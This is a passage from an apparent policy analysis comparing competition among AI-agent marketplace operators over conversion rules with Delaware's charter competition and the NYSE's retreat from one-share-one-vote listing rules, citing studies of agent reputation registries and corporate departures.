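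Virtuals also pays agents to sell on its platform. SalesTechStar's *Virtuals Protocol Launches First Revenue Network* reports payments of up to $1 million a month to agents that sell services through its Agent Commerce Protocol, which holds the buyer's money until the work is evaluated. A year of payments at the maximum would equal about a fifth of the $59 million in annual revenue that Forkast's *The Machine as Buyer* gives for Virtuals. Forkast notes that such incentives make it profitable to simulate commerce. An operator can also use direct payments to attract deployers without changing its conversion rules. In the game, such a payment would lower *m* for the operator that made it, but a rival could copy it.

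### Platforms that keep outside agents out

Large consumer platforms often ban outside agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* reports that the terms of Amazon, eBay and LinkedIn restrict automated access. A senior product manager at X threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access. American courts have allowed automated reading of pages that need no login, but platforms have more power over pages that do. A preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from the platform as well as from its user.

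On such a platform, the owner alone sets the rules, and outside agents have no right to earn anything. If most sandboxes worked this way, *m* would be close to zero, and operators could keep high fees or unfair rules as easily as tight conversion caps.

*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, explains why a platform might accept agents that users bring with them or lend out its own. It calls the lent ones "bowling-shoe" agents. A platform that accepts users' own agents saves on computing, has less liability and maintains less software. But it gives up information about how people use the site, the chance to steer them towards profitable choices, and some of its ability to keep them on the platform. A platform that supplies the agents keeps all three but may put off users who doubt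 that the agent serves them. The chapter reasons from economic theory and does not test these claims against data, and one of its authors works for Amazon.

An operator losing deployers to a rival with looser rules could also make it harder to leave, a possibility the game left out. It might require deployers to use its own agents, which would not exist outside the platform, or refuse to let them export customer histories. That would protect its conversion rule but harm deployers. New deployers might foresee this and stay away, so the tactic should work best for a platform with customers that agents cannot reach elsewhere.

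*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes norms that would limit such tactics. It argues that people should be able to use an agent to access any service they could use themselves, that platforms and agents should be open about their policies and purposes, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, by the least restrictive means available. A conversion cap that stops fraud might pass that last test, but a rule excluding agents because they also work for a rival probably would not.

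### What an agent can take with it

Money is the easiest thing to move between marketplaces. A deployer who holds USDC in its own wallet can spend or sell it no matter which marketplace the agent worked in. Setting up a new shop also takes little work. In Base's *Accepting Payments*, a deployer asks its agent to sell market data at one cent a request, and the agent configures the payment system itself.

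Common procedures make it even easier for agents to leave a marketplace. *ERC-8183*, a proposed Ethereum standard, describes how a client can put payment for a job in escrow. The client names an evaluator, who can be the client itself, and the evaluator either releases the money to the agent or returns it. If the deadline passes, anyone can trigger a refund. A marketplace may take a fee from the payment. Two marketplaces that used the standard would offer clients much the same protection, so clients would have less reason to stay behind when an agent moved from one to the other.

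Reputation is harder to move. ERC-8004, another Ethereum standard, tries to solve this with public registries that no marketplace controls. One registry gives each agent an identity in the form of a token that its owner can sell. Another records clients' ratings, and a planned third would hold independent checks of the agent's work. If this worked, and lost reputation made up half of the switching cost for the invoice-checking agent's deployer, that deployer would recover the cost of moving in less than four months instead of seven and a half.

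*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 until 13 May. It looked for working services behind the registrations and for groups of reviewers who appeared to be acting together, which often means one person controls many accounts.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
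| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appeared to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once theirs are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

About 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents had a working service. Ratings offered little help in choosing among them. Reviewers used different scales, a single extreme rating could move an agent's average, and few ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had bought anything. The software stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another wallet. An agent can claim to be the same as one on another blockchain, and nobody verifies the claim.

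A marketplace that accepted these ratings from newcomers would invite fraud, so most will probably keep relying on records of jobs they handled themselves. Forkast reports that Virtuals keeps its own reputation system. Dey and Viradecha say it is an open problem whether an agent from Agentverse could prove its identity, record and abilities on Amazon's cloud service, and they note that the large cloud companies use proprietary identity systems. An established agent therefore still stands to lose its reputation by moving, while the many Bazaar sellers who have earned only a few dollars have little to lose.

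Better identity systems would also help an operator enforce a cap. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a person banned from a platform can open new accounts. Similarly, a deployer who earned 10,000 credits a month could spread them across five accounts and convert them all under a cap of 2,000 per account. An operator can't prevent this without knowing who is behind each account. Shahidi and colleagues discuss systems that prove someone is a unique human, including one that scans people's irises, though these would need very wide adoption. An operator that favoured tight rules might therefore want to share proof of identity with its rivals but not ratings, so that deployers would still lose their ratings if they left.

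### Whether deployers move for easier conversion

Neither Ling and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues document a deployer that moved to convert its earnings more easily, nor do the operators' own accounts above. This is weak evidence that such moves don't happen, because the studies count payments and registrations rather than following individual deployers from one venue to another. Few of today's agents earn enough for a cap to affect them, and those paid in stablecoins hardly need an operator's permission to convert.

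The blockchain publicly records the seller's wallet and the facilitator's address for each x402 payment, so researchers could check whether sellers who used the largest facilitator in December 2025 had moved to others by February 2026. They would first have to remove the linked groups of wallets, or they would mostly be measuring how quickly artificial trade reacts to a fee. Moves from facilitators that screen payments to ones that do not would be more relevant, especially if they followed a refused payment. Refused payments never reach the blockchain, so researchers would need the facilitators' own records to identify them.

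A sandbox with a conversion cap would offer a cleaner test, if its operator shared its withdrawal records. If the operator lowered the cap from 3,000 to 2,000 dollars, the change would affect only deployers who earned more than 2,000, and those who earned less could serve as a comparison group. If departures rose in the first group without a similar rise in the second, that would suggest the conversion cap was the reason. Researchers would have to track earnings as well as departures, since a deployer could run a copy of its agent elsewhere without closing its old account. They would also need some way to recognise the copy, which would probably have a new wallet.

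An experiment in an artificial market could measure *m* directly. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* proposes testing agents in simulated markets, but a simulation can only measure venue shopping if participants can change venue. Researchers could create two markets that are identical except that one has a cap, and give participants different amounts of reputation to lose by switching. They could then vary the cap and count how many participants leave. Deployers who keep the converted earnings should choose the venue. If a language model chose it, the result might reflect the model's tendencies or the wording of its instructions, and tell us little about what a firm with real money at stake would do.

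## Delaware and the competition for company charters

American companies have shopped among states for their charters for more than a century, though nobody has documented AI deployers moving for easier conversion. Companies can do this because of the internal affairs doctrine, under which courts apply the law of the state that issued the charter to relations among shareholders, directors and officers, wherever the company does business. That law determines what shareholders vote on, what duties directors owe them and when shareholders can sue. Rules on wages, pollution and sales tax still depend on where the company operates.

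To incorporate in Delaware, founders file a short certificate and name an agent there to receive legal papers. They need no office or staff in the state. An existing company can move its charter with a board decision, a shareholder vote and some filings. Texas Pacific Land (2026), which has its headquarters and about 894,000 acres in Texas, moved its charter there from Delaware in November 2026. It described incorporation as its only meaningful connection to Delaware, and its shares kept trading without interruption.

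### What Delaware earns

About two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are Delaware corporations. Each pays an annual franchise tax for being incorporated there, regardless of its profits. The maximum is 200,000 dollars for most companies and 250,000 for the largest listed ones. The state also charges partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs). The figures below, in millions of dollars for fiscal years ending in June, come from *Background Detail for the Preparation of the June 2026 General Fund Revenue* (2026) by DEFAC, the state's panel of revenue forecasters.

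| | 2025, actual | 2026, estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Franchise tax, after refunds | 1,304 | 1,316 |
| Taxes on LLCs and partnerships | 522 | 575 |
| Business entity fees | 171 | 185 |
| Fees for registering claims on collateral | 33 | 35 |
| Total | 2,030 | 2,111 |

In its May forecast, DEFAC (2026) put the General Fund, the state's main account, at about 7.0 billion dollars for fiscal 2026. The franchise tax alone is about 19% of that. WHYY's *Delaware officials present updated corporate franchise numbers* puts franchise revenue at 2.1 billion dollars, or about 30%, which matches the total of the whole table. *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy* (Bouthier, 2026) puts the contribution at more than a third of the operating budget. That figure may include unclaimed property, such as uncashed cheques, which often goes to the state of incorporation when nobody can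 trace the owner.

On the middle figure, Delaware earns roughly 2,000 dollars a year per resident from companies that mostly operate elsewhere. This gives the state an obvious reason to keep those companies happy, but managers and controlling shareholders choose where a company incorporates, and their choice affects all the shareholders.

### Laxity or good law

Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic warning about this competition in his 1933 dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*, a Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores. He called it a race "not of diligence but of laxity". States had once limited companies' size, borrowing and purposes. New Jersey dropped many of these limits to attract companies from elsewhere, and New York loosened its law in 1890 after companies had left. In 1892 New York's governor approved a special charter for General Electric because the firm would otherwise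 have gone to New Jersey. In the first seven months of 1899, New Jersey chartered 1,336 companies with more than two billion dollars of authorised capital. Brandeis thought the large industrial states had loosened their limits because they considered them futile.

His footnotes contain some evidence for the other side. Arizona and South Dakota offered such cheap charters that they attracted fraudulent companies, and investors became wary of any company chartered in either state. The states had loosened their rules too far and lost business, as an operator in the sandbox game does when *k*, its own loss from loose rules, is high.

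Delaware copied New Jersey's law in 1899 and charged less. When New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, under Governor Woodrow Wilson, companies moved to Delaware. New Jersey repealed most of the changes within a few years, but the companies did not return. A sandbox operator that tightened its rules alone might also lose deployers and fail to win them back by reversing the change, since deployers who had rebuilt their reputations elsewhere would have to do so again if they returned.

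William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, revived Brandeis's complaint in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). He argued that Delaware led a "race for the bottom" in which its legislature and courts favoured managers over shareholders, helped by close ties among the state's politicians, judges and company lawyers. He proposed that states keep issuing charters but that federal law set minimum standards, for example on directors' duties and on deals in which managers have a personal interest, so that companies would gain less by choosing a lax state.

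Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that Cary had overlooked how investors would respond. If Delaware law let managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Raising money would then be more expensive for those companies, and they would fall behind competitors chartered in states with better law. Their low share prices would also tempt outsiders to buy the companies and replace the managers. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore look for law that investors liked, and states would compete to supply it.

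The argument is most convincing when a company first sells shares, because the founders then bear the loss if investors pay less for them, and less convincing for a mature company whose managers own few shares. A rule that costs shareholders 1% of the company's value may be worth a lot to the managers and still be too small to provoke a takeover. If the rule makes takeovers harder, it also weakens the threat that is supposed to discipline managers.

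Roberta Romano explained in *Law as a Product* (1985) why companies would trust Delaware. A company that incorporates in a state risks a later legislature changing the rules. Delaware depends so heavily on charter revenue that driving companies away would hurt it badly, while a large state could easily absorb the loss. It has also invested in judges, lawyers and precedents that would be worth little without the companies. Its constitution also requires two-thirds of each legislative chamber to approve changes to company law. Romano found that companies tended to move to a new state shortly before a major step, such as a first public share sale or a series of acquisitions, and that their share prices rose around the move.

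All of this makes Delaware reliable for whoever chooses where to incorporate. If managers and shareholders want the same law, Delaware's commitment protects both. Romano's mechanism leaves open which of them the commitment protects if they disagree.

### Tests of the two views

If Winter was right, Delaware companies should be worth more than similar companies incorporated elsewhere. Robert Daines tested this in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), using listed American companies from 1981 to 1996. He measured value by Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. After adjusting for differences such as size, industry and profitability, he found that Delaware companies were worth up to about 5% more. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids, which fits Winter's account of how bad managers lose their jobs.

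Guhan Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) found that the premium did not last. It extended the period to 2002 and separated companies by size. Small Delaware companies were worth more from 1991 to 1996 but not afterwards. Larger ones, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002. Even Daines's result left open whether Delaware law raised companies' value or promising companies were more likely to choose Delaware. The two studies give little support to a large benefit, but they also do not show the discount that Cary's argument would predict.

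In *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate* (2003), Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen studied whether states with more anti-takeover statutes, which help managers resist a hostile buyer, kept or attracted more public companies. They estimated that a state with all the standard statutes kept 49% of its local companies, against 23% for a state with none. Three states had passed extreme versions that many observers thought harmful to shareholders, and Bebchuk and Cohen found no sign that companies had avoided those states.

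This is the strongest evidence for Cary's side, but it comes from a comparison across states, and local managers may have lobbied for protection in states where they already meant to stay. Marcel Kahan, in *The Demand for Corporate Law* (2006), compared the same kinds of choice and found that flexible statutes and good courts attracted companies, with little sign that takeover protection did. Delaware also has a milder anti-takeover law than many other states, yet still has most of the market. Romano treated takeover law as an exception to a generally healthy competition. That may be right, but managers' and shareholders' interests differ most in takeovers, so a harmful race should appear there first.

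### Who competes with Delaware

In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002), Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued that states other than Delaware hardly tried to compete for companies, as both sides of the Cary–Winter debate had assumed they did. Most states earned almost nothing extra when a public company incorporated there, because they did not charge as Delaware did. Many had copied parts of Delaware's statute, but none had built a court comparable to its Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide company disputes without juries. A rival would have needed years to build up a similar body of decisions, and its politicians would have left office before the revenue arrived.

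Kahan and Kamar's finding that Delaware had no serious rivals weakens both Cary's argument and Winter's, because Delaware could have become somewhat laxer or stricter without losing much business. Most companies were choosing between Delaware and their home state, which also explains why Bebchuk and Cohen found such a large advantage for home states.

Mark Roe's *Delaware's Competition* (2003) identified the federal government as a different rival. Congress and the SEC can take over any part of company law, and Delaware's lawmakers and judges know it. In 1977, with Cary's proposal under discussion, the Delaware Supreme Court made it harder for majority owners to force out minority shareholders, a change Roe connects with the federal threat. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which set national rules on matters such as audit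 committees and loans to executives. Delaware therefore has a reason to avoid rules so lax that they cause a national scandal. But the federal government usually acts only on conspicuous problems, which leaves Delaware room for small changes that favour managers.

### The departures since 2024

Delaware has faced more competition for company charters since January 2024, when Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, worth about $56 billion. She found that Musk had dominated the negotiations and that shareholders had approved the deal without full information. Musk urged companies to leave Delaware, and Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas that June. Other companies had followed by the time the Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025.

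Rival states had meanwhile begun to compete seriously for charters. Texas opened a business court in September 2024. In 2025 it let companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. That same year, Nevada strengthened its legal protection for directors' decisions. According to Taft's *Is the Reincorporation of Public Companies Away From Delaware (DEXIT) a Thing?*, some rival states market themselves aggressively and have lower franchise taxes.

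A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026) describes the first serious test of the Texas threshold. A Southwest Airlines shareholder with 100 shares sued over the end of the airline's free checked bags, and a federal court dismissed the case because the holding was too small. SpaceX has also adopted a 3% threshold. At the $1.77 trillion valuation of its 2026 share sale, shareholders would together need about $53 billion of stock to bring such a suit.

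Delaware responded in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026) describes as designed to counter any notion of a wave of departures. The law mainly covers deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) traces the companies' complaints to rulings such as *In re Match Group*, which had widened the courts' review of these deals. After *Match*, a controlling shareholder who wanted to avoid a full trial of the deal's fairness needed approval from both a committee of independent directors and the other shareholders in a vote. SB 21 requires only one of the two, unless the controller is taking the company private. It also limits shareholders' access to company records, which they often need before they can sue.

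Shareholders challenged the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. As Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains, the Delaware Supreme Court had to decide whether the new protections unlawfully removed power from the Court of Chancery and whether the law could end claims that arose before it passed. On 27 February 2026 the court upheld SB 21 on both points.

The counts since then differ because they cover different companies and dates. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* found that 33 companies worth at least 250 million dollars left Delaware between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, while five moved in. Delaware had gained a net four in 2022 and 2023. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada, and Dell, worth 258 billion dollars, was the largest. ExxonMobil also moved to Texas at that time, but from New Jersey. The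 law firm Foley & Lardner counted about 49 Delaware companies that proposed a move between January 2024 and March 2026 and concluded that SB 21 had not materially slowed the pace. None of these counts can rule out that the pace would have been faster without SB 21.

New companies still mostly choose Delaware. Analysis Group puts its share of larger initial public offerings (IPOs), a company's first sale of shares to the public, at 77% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. The 2026 share was only 7% when weighted by value, almost entirely because SpaceX chose Texas. The law professors Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman put the 2025 share at 61.8% in the abstract carried by Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026), probably because they counted a different set of companies. They also suggest treating the franchise tax as a perpetuity, a payment that never ends.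 At a discount rate of 8%, a yearly tax of 250,000 dollars is worth about 3.1 million dollars today, which could pay for a good deal of legal work on a move.

The departures have hardly affected Delaware's budget so far. If all 33 companies had paid the maximum franchise tax, the state would have lost about $8 million a year, or 0.6% of its revenue from that tax. DEFAC still expected that revenue to rise slightly in fiscal 2027. Fewer companies had left when the legislature passed SB 21, so it was responding much more to the threat of departures than to lost revenue.

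Proposals to leave Delaware won more support at companies with a large shareholder. In six of the twelve departures in early 2026, the largest shareholder held more than a third of the votes. Four of those six companies held a vote, with support between 70% and 94%, and the other two moved by written consent, without a shareholder meeting. At the six companies without such a holder, support ranged from 50% to 63%. Morrison (2026), in *Shareholder Approval Is Not Guaranteed for Texas and Nevada Reincorporations*, reports that five votes at sizeable, widely held companies averaged support from 53% of outstanding shares, and two of the five failed.

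So ordinary shareholders can stop a move when nobody controls the company, but they don't always object. *Reincorporations* (2026) cites voting disclosures showing that BlackRock, the largest asset manager, backed almost every company seeking to move to Texas. BlackRock may see little harm in Texas law, or even some benefit from fewer lawsuits. If Texas law reduces what shareholders can recover from dishonest managers, it could take years and a few scandals before share prices reflect it.

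### The California effect

David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) describes the California effect, in which strict rules spread from a large market. He contrasted it with a "Delaware effect", his term for states loosening rules to attract business. This is unrelated to the premium that Daines measured. California set tougher limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States, and federal law let it keep them. Manufacturers built cars that met the limits so that they could sell there. They then had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere, and some had reason to want them, because competitors that had not adapted would have to catch up. Other states adopted California's standards, and in 1990 Congress moved the national rules towards them.

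A company can escape Delaware's company law by moving its charter to Texas, and it keeps all its customers. A carmaker that moves its charter or factory out of California must still meet the state's limits on every car it sells there, so it can escape them only by giving up its California customers. If the limits had applied only to companies chartered in California, carmakers could have avoided them by moving their charters to another state.

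The California effect also has limits. It requires a market big enough to justify meeting its standards, and producing one version for everyone has to cost less than producing two. Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer (2012) found in *Does the 'California Effect' Operate Across Borders?* that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to strict markets tended to have stricter emission standards. That evidence comes from one industry with high fixed costs, whereas a software company can often serve strict and lax customers differently at almost no extra cost.

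### What carries over to sandbox operators

A conversion rule resembles company law more than car emissions rules, because it stops binding a deployer that leaves the sandbox. It would work more like California's emissions rules if the buyers that deployers most want, or the banks that receive the money, refused to deal with earnings from loosely run sandboxes.

In both companies and sandboxes, the people who choose the rules are separate from the people harmed by bad ones, but shareholders can protect themselves better than the people a loose sandbox could harm. Shareholders can vote in many cases, sell their shares, and pay less for shares in a company with poor legal protection. Winter's argument may also apply to buyers in a sandbox, who can stay away, but not to outsiders hurt by a crash or a theft, because no price adjusts to reflect the risk to them.

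The number of large companies that have left Delaware also gives a rough estimate of *m*, the share of customers who move when a looser rival appears. Analysis Group counts 3,579 listed companies above its size threshold nationwide. If about 60% were Delaware companies, roughly 1.5% of those have left in two and a half years. This is far below the *m* of 60% in the sandbox game, although more might have left if Delaware had not changed its law. With two operators and *m* at 1.5%, opening would be profitable only if loose rules cost an operator less than about 1.5% of its revenue. Delaware opened anyway, perhaps because it expected SB 21 to cost it almost nothing. Shareholders bear most of any harm, and the state collects the same franchise tax. Low mobility is therefore weak protection when the rule-setter loses little from loose rules.

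Delaware charges more than its rivals and still keeps most of its companies, largely because its judges and precedents are hard to reproduce. Texas needed a new statute and a new court to compete, and it still has only a few years of decisions. Sandbox operators could build a similar advantage, such as a long record of settling disputes between agents fairly, which would let them keep a tighter cap than their rivals without losing many deployers. A high cap would not protect an operator in the same way, because a rival can quickly announce a higher one.

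Romano's point about commitment is less reassuring for sandboxes. An operator whose only income is deployers' fees can credibly promise them not to tighten conversion later. Deployers would welcome that promise, but the operator might need to break it if fraud rose or a crash began to spread. Delaware's two-thirds rule applies to both loosening and tightening. A sandbox operator could instead restrict only loosening, for example by promising public notice before it raises the cap while keeping the power to lower it at once.

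The pressure from large customers would probably be stronger in a sandbox. Because Delaware caps its tax, it lost no more when Dell left than it would have if a much smaller listed company had. An operator that takes a percentage would lose far more if its biggest deployers left than if small ones did. Those large deployers could ask for private exemptions, which rivals and outsiders would find harder to see than a change in a state's law.

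Roe treats the federal government, which can replace state rules, as a rival to Delaware. Sandbox operators in different countries may have no such rival, because they have no common authority above them. Even where such an authority exists, it doesn't always push towards stricter rules. In September 2025 the SEC said it would no longer delay a share sale because the company required investors to arbitrate their claims instead of suing in court. Akin's *Is It Time to DExit?* lists that statement among the events that preceded the rise in companies leaving Delaware. SpaceX paired its Texas charter with such a requirement.

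## Stock exchanges and shares with unequal votes

A stock exchange resembles a sandbox operator more closely than Delaware does. It is a business that runs a market, sets conditions for entry and earns fees from the companies those conditions restrain. For about sixty years the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) refused, with few exceptions, to list companies whose common shares carried unequal votes. The rule protected ordinary shareholders, but managers chose where to list. When many managers began to want unequal votes in the 1980s, the NYSE had to weigh keeping the rule against the risk of losing their companies.

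### Why the rule lasted

*The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19C-4* (Bainbridge, 1991) traces the NYSE's ban on non-voting common shares to the exchange's 1925 decision to list the carmaker Dodge Brothers. Dodge had sold the public $130 million worth of bonds, preferred shares and non-voting common shares, while an investment bank controlled the company through voting shares that had cost it only $2.25 million. After a public outcry, the NYSE announced in January 1926 that it would look carefully at voting control in future applications. It formally barred non-voting common shares in 1940, but made a prominent exception for Ford in 1956.

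The NYSE's rivals were less strict. The American Stock Exchange (Amex) accepted shares with up to ten times the votes of others if holders of the shares with fewer votes could elect a quarter of the board. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran the computerised Nasdaq market, had no voting rule at all. For decades these differences mattered little, because a NYSE listing brought prestige and made shares easier to trade, which probably lowered a company's cost of capital. One survey found only 30 companies with non-voting or unequal common shares on American markets between 1940 and 1978. By the 1980s Nasdaq had closed much of the gap in prestige and ease of trading, and a growing number of companies that qualified for the NYSE did not move to it.

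### General Motors and the exchanges' retreat

Hostile takeovers gave managers a reason to want more votes, since a buyer cannot remove managers who can outvote it. Unequal shares let managers gain control without investing more money. In one kind of plan, a company offered to exchange its ordinary shares for new ones with ten votes each and a lower dividend. Most investors kept their ordinary shares for the higher dividend. If managers held 92 of 1,000 shares and only they accepted, they would have 920 votes against 908 for everyone else.

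In 1984 General Motors announced that it would issue shares with half a vote each, which it used to buy the computer services company Electronic Data Systems. The NYSE should have delisted General Motors under its own rule, but it suspended enforcement and appointed a committee. By December 1986, 29 companies on the exchange had shares with unequal votes and at least seven more had plans pending, according to a commissioner at the hearing recorded in the SEC's *One Share, One Vote* (1986). The 29 were about 2% of the NYSE's roughly 1,500 listed companies.

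The exchange loosened its terms as it worked on a new rule. In May 1985 it was considering a limit of ten votes to one. When it asked the SEC to approve a change in September 1986, it had dropped that limit, along with a two-thirds shareholder vote and a requirement that shareholders periodically reconfirm the arrangement. Companies would need approval only from a majority of their independent directors and from holders of a majority of the publicly owned shares.

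John Phelan, the NYSE's chairman, told the SEC that he still believed in one share, one vote but that his exchange could not apply it alone. Amex chairman Arthur Levitt said his exchange could not keep even its weaker rule if the NYSE gave way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reluctant Exchanges Back End to 1 Share, 1 Vote Rule*. That month the Amex filed a proposal to drop its restrictions, and the smaller Pacific Stock Exchange asked to allow unequal votes. A year earlier, Levitt had warned Congress about "a race to the bottom," as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Board May End Its Rule of 1 Share, 1 Vote* (1985) reported.

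An exchange that wants to please its customers has some reason to blame its rivals. Phelan also thought an exchange had little right to overrule these plans, since shareholders had approved many of them. But the companies' own representatives also mentioned competition. In *Excerpts from Statement of Richard H. Troy* (1986), Troy told the SEC on behalf of corporate secretaries that they valued the NYSE and did not want competition over voting rights to jeopardise it.

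None of these accounts documents a wave of companies leaving the NYSE to get unequal votes, and companies had no need to leave once the exchange had stopped enforcing the rule. IFLR's *The revival of dual class shares* attributes the relaxation to companies' threats to move. Phelan was also thinking of companies that had not yet listed, and expected the rule eventually to make hundreds of growing firms ineligible. An operator in the sandbox game can likewise lose business if new deployers, who have no reputation to give up, go straight to a rival with looser rules.

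Phelan and Levitt both said they would prefer stricter rules across all three markets, yet the markets could not agree on any. In June 1985 they met the SEC's chairman to discuss a one share, one vote rule for all three, but the Amex and the NASD were unwilling or unable to adopt it. Talks in 1987 on a milder standard, which the NASD was already drafting, also failed. The Amex reportedly resisted, although Levitt had told the SEC that his exchange would raise its standards if the over-the-counter market did the same.

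### Rule 19c-4 and the court

The SEC then adopted its own rule, Rule 19c-4, in July 1988. It barred exchanges and the NASD from listing a company that took any action to nullify, restrict or disparately reduce the voting rights of its existing common shareholders. Only two small exchanges, in Spokane and in the Intermountain region, were exempt. A company could still go public with two classes of shares, or later issue new shares with fewer votes, because neither took votes away from existing shares.

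The rule applied even if shareholders had approved the change. The SEC argued that voting did not protect shareholders well because of collective action problems. Each small shareholder has little reason to study a proposal, since one person's vote will rarely decide it. In an exchange offer, an investor who expects the managers to gain control anyway may as well take the higher dividend. Bainbridge thought the problem was instead managers' conflict of interest when they proposed plans that protected their own jobs, so regulators should concentrate on plans where that conflict was serious.

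The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, challenged the rule, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, struck it down in June 1990. *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent* (1990) depended on the difference between two SEC powers. Exchanges must submit their own rule changes to the SEC, which approves those consistent with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The SEC can also amend exchanges' rules on its own initiative, but only for certain purposes. For this rule, the SEC relied on the broadest of these, furthering "the purposes" of the act.

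The SEC relied on the act's section on proxies, the forms through which absent shareholders vote, and argued that its purpose was to ensure fair voting. The court answered that Congress had mainly wanted shareholders to receive honest information before they voted. Rule 19c-4 instead controlled what they could decide, even with full disclosure and a fair procedure. If the SEC could do this, the court saw nothing to stop it from using exchange listings to write a national company law on independent directors, quorums and other matters that Congress had left to the states. The judges expressly took no view on whether the rule was wise, and wrote that the SEC should turn to Congress if it thought shareholder voting did not work.

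After the judgment, the exchanges could still adopt the same standard themselves. The NYSE had written the provisions of Rule 19c-4 into its rulebook in 1989 and kept them there. The NASD adopted a similar standard for Nasdaq's larger companies in October 1990, which left the Amex as the only one of the three main markets without one. The NYSE and Nasdaq kept a strict standard without being legally required to, which is some evidence that restraint can last once rival exchanges have adopted it. But the takeover boom had faded by then, so fewer managers were pressing for unequal votes. The NYSE also later exempted any of its companies that had broken the standard since the judgment, which suggests it may not have enforced the standard consistently.

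### The common policy of 1994

In February 1994 the SEC, now headed by the former Amex chairman Levitt, asked the three markets to adopt a uniform rule and supplied the wording (Lipton 1994). The markets filed nearly identical text that summer, and the SEC approved it in December (*Order Granting Approval to Rule Changes*, 1994). The policy forbids listed companies to reduce or restrict existing shareholders' voting rights "through any corporate action or issuance of stock".

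The policy also makes it hard for companies to shop for a lenient reading of the rule. Each market advises its own companies and publishes its interpretations, and the others honour that advice. If one market expels a company for breaking the policy, the other two will not list it. If a company leaves a market voluntarily so that it can issue forbidden shares, generally none of the three will list it. The SEC thought these procedures were necessary because companies would otherwise press the markets to weaken the policy until little of it remained.

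The 1994 policy required much less of companies than the proposals in the failed talks of the 1980s. In 1985 the markets had discussed one share, one vote for every company, which would have put General Motors and others in breach. The 1994 policy prohibited only future reductions in existing shareholders' votes. Companies with unequal shares could keep them and even issue more high-vote shares, which Rule 19c-4 had generally prohibited. When the NYSE consulted on a draft, it received 93 letters in favour and 39 against. Only two commenters wrote to the SEC about the final version, and the one opponent, a pension fund for Houston firefighters, thought it too weak.

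With only three markets, each could also see whether the others were keeping to the policy. The SEC could bring an enforcement action against a market that failed to apply its own rules, so each had less reason to fear that a rival would quietly ignore the policy. Sandbox operators who agreed on a cap would need similar monitoring and enforcement, because an operator can stop enforcing a conversion rule without formally changing it, as the NYSE did with its voting rule in 1984.

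The SEC also had to decide whether the policy unduly restricted competition, and found that it did not. The policy set only a minimum, so each market could still choose a stricter standard and compete over fees, services and trading quality. Competition law might treat an agreement between sandbox operators differently if no regulator had approved it.

The policy still allows the easiest route to unequal votes, which is for a company to have them when it goes public. The reasoning is that nobody loses a vote they already had and buyers know what they are getting. In 2013, when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the NYSE and Nasdaq to require equal votes, *Here We Go Again* (2013) described it as fairly common for newly listed companies to give founders and managers shares with ten times the votes. Kenneth Moelis kept 97% of the votes in his investment bank when it went public in 2014.

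The Council of Institutional Investors, a group of large shareholders, asked both exchanges in 2018 to make new companies convert to equal votes within seven years of listing, according to IR Impact's *CII petitions exchanges for dual-class sunsets* (2018). The limits the court set in 1990 still mattered a year later, when the council acknowledged doubts about the SEC's power to force such a change and suggested that the SEC ask Congress for clear authority, according to IR Impact's *SEC investor advocate seeks action on dual-class shares* (2019). Nasdaq defended companies' flexibility.

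The NYSE's interpretation of the policy created a smaller gap. The policy lists issuing shares with fewer votes through an exchange offer as an example of a forbidden action, but in a published ruling the NYSE allowed a company to offer shares with a tenth of a vote in exchange for shares with one vote. The NYSE may have had good reasons, and because it published the ruling, investors and the other markets could at least see the exception.

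### Hong Kong, Singapore and London

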